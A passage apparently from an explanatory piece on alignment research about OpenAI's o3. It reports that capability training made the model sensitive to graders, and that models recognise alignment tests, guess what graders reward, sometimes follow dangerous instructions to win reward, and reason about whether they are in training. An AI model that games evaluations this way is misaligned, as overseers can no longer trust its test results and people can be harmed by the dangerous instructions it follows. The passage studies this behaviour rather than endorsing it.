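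The tested versions of o3 had not gone through safety training, so the result does not show how the finished product behaves. The method also measures only the model's choices, not what happens inside it when it makes them. Still, the result is good evidence that training for skill can change a disposition, since nobody set out to make graders influence o3's choices.

Reward-seeking can also produce mistakes that look like disobedience. According to OpenAI, a model may correctly recognise an alignment test but guess wrongly what the test rewards. For example, it might follow a dangerous instruction because it assumes that graders always reward obedience. By the end of training for skill, some models reasoned about tests and rewards so elaborately that researchers struggled to tell whether a model believed it was in training.

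This makes the encouraging results on beneficial traits harder to interpret. A model could do better on dozens of alignment evaluations because it had become more honest or because it had become better at guessing what their writers want. The evaluations based on real use make the second explanation less likely but don't rule it out. Giving two copies of the beneficially trained model opposite beliefs about graders would be a more direct test.
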